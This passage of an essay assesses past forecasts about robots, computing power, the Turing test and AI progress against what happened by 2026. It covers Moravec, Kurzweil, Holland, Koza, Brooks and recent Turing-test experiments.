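Moravec made a more detailed forecast about a robot vacuum cleaner. The owner would unpack it and switch it on, and it would explore and map the house by itself. It would then clean when nobody was home and return to a dock to recharge and empty its dust, and the owner would clear the dock about once a month. The first Roomba, which iRobot launched in 2002, had no map. Other makers sold vacuum cleaners with maps from about 2010, and in 2018 iRobot offered one that mapped the house and emptied itself. Moravec had described this product almost exactly,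 but expected it about eight years too early.

The general household robot, which he first expected from about 2010 and then from 2020, has not arrived. In mid-2026, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to cope with the steps, clutter and narrow passages of just about any American home. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he had praised the navigation of two home robots, Amazon's Astro and Matic's vacuum cleaner, but neither could manage a single step. He had a low opinion of the humanoid robots that many companies were promoting. Their makers' plans for private homes relied on a person steering the robot remotely, their batteries lasted minutes rather than hours, and they could not get up after a fall.

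Brooks has a stake in the question because he co-founded iRobot and his current company sells wheeled robots to warehouses. But makers of humanoid robots had started to say similar things. He quotes a December 2025 *Wall Street Journal* article in which one of them, a former Apple engineer, compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer.

This record counts against the economic part of Moravec's plan. He expected sales of simple robots to pay for more capable ones. Simple robots did sell, and iRobot alone put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. But those sales led to better vacuum cleaners, not to robots with arms that could fetch things and scrub toilets, and iRobot filed for bankruptcy in December 2025. Kling was right about this market when he objected at Indiana that customers buy machines for particular jobs.

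A lack of computing power no longer explains the delay. Moravec thought a lizard-like robot needed 5,000 MIPS and a monkey-like one 5 million. A $1,000 graphics card of 2025 does about 5.6 × 10^13 calculations a second, or 56 million MIPS if each calculation counts as one instruction. A $2,000 card reaches his figure for the whole brain, yet robots still can't get around a house as a three-year-old does. By Moravec's own test, this would mean that brains have something computers lack. But the cause may lie in robots' bodies. Brooks blames them for much of the trouble, especially hands that cannot sense and control force, which more computing power does not fix.

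The order of events also differs from Moravec's forecast, which put human-like reasoning last. Computers can now hold a conversation, but nobody has yet demonstrated a robot that can get around almost any home. Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that it is easier to make computers match adults on intelligence tests than match a one-year-old at seeing and moving, but in his timetable he assumed that engineers would solve the harder problem first.

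### What $1,000 buys

Kurzweil told Spicer in 2009 that $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second by 2019, even with conventional silicon chips. He called this part of his forecast "pretty non-controversial".

In 2019 a graphics card costing about $1,000 did around 1.3 × 10^13 calculations a second, so Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 was too high by a factor of about 750. By 2025 the figure had risen to 5.6 × 10^13. It had doubled about every three years, while Kurzweil had assumed it would double in less than one. His target is still 180 times higher, or seven and a half doublings away. At the recent pace, $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations a second in the late 2040s.

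The shortfall is smaller if less precise arithmetic counts. Nvidia advertises 1.8 × 10^15 operations a second for the card, but these use four-bit numbers, which can take only 16 values, and the figure assumes that the chip can skip half the operations. Even this is less than a fifth of what Kurzweil predicted for 2019.

Moravec did better because he set a lower target and a later date. The $2,000 card fits in a home computer and does about 10^14 calculations a second, which matches his target of 100 million MIPS. This comparison is generous to Moravec because a graphics card reaches that speed only when it can do thousands of similar calculations at once, whereas he was counting general-purpose instructions.

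### Kurzweil's marks for his own work

*The Age of Spiritual Machines* also made predictions about life in 2009, and Kurzweil graded them himself in January 2010. The blogger Michael Anissimov had listed seven that seemed to be wrong, and Kurzweil objected that he had made 108. He judged 89 entirely correct and 13 "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years. He rated three as partly correct, two as about ten years off and one as wrong. The first two groups make up 102 of the 108, or 94.4 per cent.

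John Rennie, a former editor in chief of *Scientific American*, criticised this tally later that year in IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*. Kurzweil had not yet published the marks for each prediction, so Rennie worked from Kurzweil's defence of the seven. One was that chips with stacked circuits would be common in 2009. Kurzweil said that many if not most chips already had them, but according to a 2008 market survey, such chips would reach only about a quarter of the memory market by 2015, and about 6 per cent of the rest. Kurzweil had also predicted spectacles that project images into the eye. He counted this as correct because a few existed, and said he had never claimed they would be common.

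Rennie also gave an example of a forecast that was only partly right. Kurzweil correctly predicted that people in 2009 would mainly use portable computers, in many sizes and shapes. But he wrongly added that these would commonly be built into rings, earrings and clothing, and that people would typically have at least a dozen on and around their bodies, linked in a network.

The mark for such a prediction depends on the marking rule. Suppose that a prediction has four independent parts, and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true:

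All four true: 0.8^4 ≈ 41%

At least one true: 1 − 0.2^4 ≈ 99.8%

A strict marker and a lenient one could therefore assess forecasts for the same year and disagree completely about the forecaster's accuracy. Kurzweil wrote the predictions, divided them into separate items and marked them himself, so his score of 94.4 per cent is weak evidence of his accuracy.

Rennie also complained that Kurzweil's best predictions were not original. In 1990 Kurzweil foresaw the public use of computer networks, but by 1987 the French were already using almost three million Minitel terminals to look up telephone numbers and chat with strangers. This affects how much credit Kurzweil deserves for insight, but the prediction was still correct, and it is useful to forecast which existing technology will spread.

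Other people's assessments of Kurzweil's predictions are more informative than his own. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, recruited volunteers through an online forum to judge the predictions for 2009, and they gave mixed marks, well below those Kurzweil gave himself. In 2020 another group of volunteers judged his predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them false. The forum's members were more interested in artificial intelligence than most people, so hostility to the subject probably doesn't explain the low marks.

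### Passing the Turing test

In Turing's original game, an interrogator had to work out which of two players was a woman and which was a man pretending to be one. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He also predicted that by about 2000, interrogators would correctly identify the machine no more than 70 per cent of the time after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a prediction and not his criterion, though people often quote it as the standard for passing. The prediction has roughly come true, a couple of decades late. In an online game with over 1.5 million players, people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model, and those who had a model identified it correctly only 60 per cent of the time.

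The best-known experiment is closer to Turing's design. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had each interrogator spend five minutes exchanging messages with a person and a machine at the same time, on a split screen, and then say which was the person. One group of participants consisted of 126 undergraduates, and the other of 158 people from a paid online panel. The machines were two recent language models (GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B), an older one (GPT-4o), and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s.

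Some models received only a short instruction that they were taking part in a Turing test. In other trials, the researchers added the persona of an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (Dolan, 2026) also reports a later run with fifteen-minute conversations and 205 new participants. The percentages measure how often interrogators chose the machine as the person.

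| Machine | Five minutes, persona | Five minutes, no persona | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% | not tested |
| GPT-5 | not tested | not tested | 59% (persona) |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% | 56% (persona) |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% | not tested |
| ELIZA | not applicable | 23% | 17% |

A perfect imitation would score 50 per cent, because the interrogators could only guess. By that standard LLaMa, at 56 per cent, imitated people better than GPT-4.5, at 73 per cent. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* calls LLaMa statistically indistinguishable from the people it competed with. GPT-4.5's higher score means that the interrogators noticed a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it. They tended to take typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a person, and the persona included all three.

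Tripling the time did not help interrogators against LLaMa. The lower figure for GPT-5 is harder to interpret because both the model and the conversation length changed.

Other tests have had mixed results. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model tested in Finland met a criterion the researchers had set in advance. Of the judges' 36 final judgements, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few games, the true success rate among judges who reached a decision could be anywhere from about a third to about two thirds. Speech is harder to fake than text. *Human or Machine?* (2026) found that human judges classified spoken dialogues correctly 73 per cent of the time.

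### The bet

None of these experiments settles the bet between Kurzweil and Kapor, which has much stricter rules. In *A wager on the Turing test*, Kurzweil (2002) explained that three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, spending two hours with each, for a total of 24 hours across the three judges. Interrogators in the five-minute experiment had about two and a half minutes with each partner, so a judge in the bet has about 48 times as long.

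The computer then has to meet two conditions:

- At least two of the three judges must decide that it is human.
- The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as that of two of the three people.

The ranking is strict enough that a machine nobody could distinguish from a person might still lose a trial. If the judges could not tell the candidates apart and ranked them at random, the computer would come in the top two of four about half the time, and somewhat more often because ties count in its favour. Kurzweil has some protection, since each session includes at least three trials and he can call for sessions before the final one in 2029 if he finds the money.

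The rules seem to allow a persona, because all the candidates may invent their life histories. Memory shouldn't be a serious obstacle either, since two hours of typing at 40 words a minute produces about 4,800 words from each side, which a current model can hold in its input. The choice of judges is a bigger risk for Kurzweil. A committee of three picks them, and Kapor or someone he names sits on it. Most interrogators in the experiments made small talk, but an expert with two hours could look for the mistakes that language models make and people don't, or for knowledge that no one person would have.

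In August 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance of a pass under these rules at 85 per cent. Kurzweil has not tried to win on weak evidence. In 2014 the organisers of another contest announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed the test. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, published his own conversation with it and expected a long period of dubious claims.

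If Kurzweil wins, he will have been right about the date but wrong about some of his reasons. In a 2005 passage included in AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he said that passing the Turing test would indicate "intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". The models that passed in the experiments did so partly by appearing less knowledgeable than they were, and Bergen now thinks the test increasingly measures how humanlike a machine seems. Kurzweil also expected the software to come from models of the brain's regions, but developers trained language models on text without needing brain scans.

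### Go and the progress of software

Holland had used Go to show that faster computers would not be enough. Go programs were still weak in 2000, and the first big improvement came in 2006 from a new method. A program using it played out a position many times with partly random moves and counted how often each side won, which gave a rough score for positions that nobody knew how to evaluate by rule.

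In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. It used one neural network to suggest promising moves and another to estimate who was winning. It had learned from records of human games and then from playing against itself. A later version, AlphaGo Zero, learned only from its own games and beat the 2016 version 100 to 0. It ran on four of Google's specialised chips during play, compared with 48 for the older one.

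Holland was therefore right that Go needed better software, but AlphaGo, which he would have doubted, arrived only 16 years later. Go also has what he said harder problems lack, a clear definition of winning, so a program can score its own attempts millions of times without human help. AlphaGo's success does not show that machines can learn the same way on problems where nobody can say what counts as winning.

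Superhuman Go programs also turned out to have weaknesses. In 2023 an American amateur, Kellin Pelrine, won 14 of 15 games against a leading program with a strategy that another computer program had found. He slowly surrounded a group of the program's stones, but the program did not react to the threat, which most human players would have noticed.

Holland's more general claim, that software lags behind Moore's law, was hard to check in 2000, but software progress can now be measured for language models. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, more than twice the pace of Moore's law if that is taken as a doubling every 18 months. Holland may have described the previous thirty years correctly, but the trend did not last in this field. The estimate is based on how well models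 predict text, so it does not cover operating systems or the lizard, which Holland considered a harder problem than chess or Go, according to the notes at Ceptual Institute.

### Brain-seconds after GPT-4

Koza's brain-second, 10^15 operations, makes it possible to compare his experiments with a modern language model. OpenAI has not published how much computing it used to train GPT-4, the model that came out in 2023, but outside estimates are around 2 × 10^25 operations:

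2 × 10^25 / 10^15 = 2 × 10^10 brain-seconds ≈ 630 years

Koza had begun to match human designers with one to three brain-seconds of computing, and he took this as a sign that a mind would need vastly more. He was right about the direction, since training GPT-4 took about ten billion times as much computing as producing his filters and other small designs.

One of Koza's operations is a connection in the brain passing on a signal, while one of GPT-4's is the addition or multiplication of two numbers. Nobody knows how many additions and multiplications are equivalent to one such signal, so the comparison does not show that GPT-4 had 630 years of experience. The figure also falls to a little over six years with the higher count of brain connections that neuroscientists usually give.

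The searches also differ. Genetic programming makes changes partly at random and keeps what works. Neural network training calculates whether raising or lowering each adjustable number would reduce the error, and changes them all together. One operation in this training may achieve far more than one of Koza's. GPT-4 also started with an enormous amount of text, and the total leaves out the many seconds human brains spent thinking to write it.

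### Computing or methods?

The history of neural networks partly supports both Moravec, who put computing power first, and Holland, who put ideas first. In his January scorecard, Brooks traces the artificial neuron in today's models to work finished by 1960. The neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and passes the sum through a simple function. The standard ways of arranging and training such neurons date from about 1970 to 1982. After another thirty years of slow progress, networks with about twelve layers suddenly beat other methods of computer vision. Much of what had changed in the meantime was computer speed and the amount of data, as Moravec would have expected.

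But language models also depend on a design called the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. It lets a network compare each word in a passage with every other, and it suits chips that do many calculations at once. Without it or an equally good design, the same computers would have produced worse models.

Neither explanation is enough on its own. If the Stanford panel had had the design of GPT-4 in 2000, training it would have taken about 630 million years on one 1,000-MIPS computer, or 630 years on a million of them. People have had fast computers for years, but evolving programs by Koza's method has not produced anything like GPT-4. Epoch AI's researchers estimated that growth in computing had contributed more than better methods.

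That growth came mainly from companies spending more. Kurzweil's curve shows how much computing a fixed sum buys, and $1,000 bought far less than he forecast. Training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Brooks puts the cost of new models in the billions. Raising a budget from $1,000 to $100 million increases the available computing 100,000-fold, the same gain as 25 years of Moore's law at 18 months per doubling. This helps to explain how Kurzweil could miss his hardware target by so much and still have a good chance of winning his bet. The recent pace depends on investment as well as engineering, and budgets cannot keep growing at this rate for decades.

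### Brooks's scorecards and the word "never"

The forecasters have more failures in the table partly because the sceptics made fewer claims that can be checked. Hawkins said in 2008 that runaway growth in machine intelligence would never happen, a prediction that could be proved wrong but never confirmed. Most of the other sceptics gave no date.

Brooks is the exception, because on 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots, artificial intelligence and space travel, and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many were that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year. Such predictions are safer than ordinary ones, since delay cannot refute them and technology is often late. They were still worth making, because other people were promising many of the same things much sooner.

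He judges that his predictions have held up well and that he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. The predictions he counts as failed include one that a conversational agent with long-term context would be on the market by 2025, because he thinks current models lack a proper memory for past events. Others might count it as met, since chatbots already have memory features.

He also marks his own predictions generously in places. He had predicted that a "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He admits that he had no idea what it would be, but he counts language models as a success. Language models are a form of deep learning, though, as his own history of the neuron makes clear.

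Brooks also predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He had meant cars without any human help, but in 2026 he agreed to count services whose staff can step in remotely, which made his prediction harder to fulfil. He still expects to be right, because Waymo, the leading company, had service in five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026.

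In 2008 Brooks listed four abilities that a general intelligence would need. Computers now do well at two of them, recognising objects and using language, though they make some mistakes that a small child would not. Robots still lack the manual dexterity of a six-year-old, and Brooks expects robot hands in everyday use to remain "pathetic" compared with human ones beyond 2036. The social understanding of an eight-year-old is harder to judge, because a model can describe other people's feelings in text without having to look after anyone. His doubts about robots have held up better than doubts about computers' ability to use language, and even Brooks reports real progress in programs that help people write software.

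### Minds, copies and successors

Success in conversation does not answer Searle's objection, since he had assumed that a program would pass the test and denied that it would understand anything. Dolan reports that Jones and Bergen also warn against treating a pass as evidence of consciousness. Their own results support this warning, because interrogators chose ELIZA as the person in 23 per cent of the five-minute conversations even though it mostly turned people's statements back into questions.

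Kurzweil had predicted something easier to observe, that people would come to accept machines as conscious because the machines were convincing. The experiments do not test this either, because the interrogators who chose GPT-4.5 thought they were talking to a person. Kurzweil's prediction was about people who know they are talking to a machine and still believe it has experiences.

Kurzweil expected uploading to be possible by 2029, and nobody is close to it. Horgan's neural code remains unsolved. In 2024 researchers published a complete map of the connections in an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and a map of connections is not a working model, as research on the roundworm had already shown. Horgan was right that copying a mind would be very hard. But he also doubted that machines would get far in other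 ways, and they have, without anyone solving the neural code.

Whether a machine has replaced human workers is harder to measure than its performance on a test, because a machine can seem to do a job alone while people do part of it out of sight. On 20 December 2025, a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a stop sign, but they sometimes asked a human to confirm. The cars encountered more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and requests came in faster than staff could answer them, so cars stopped and blocked junctions. Waymo also pays people about $20 to close a door that a passenger has left open.
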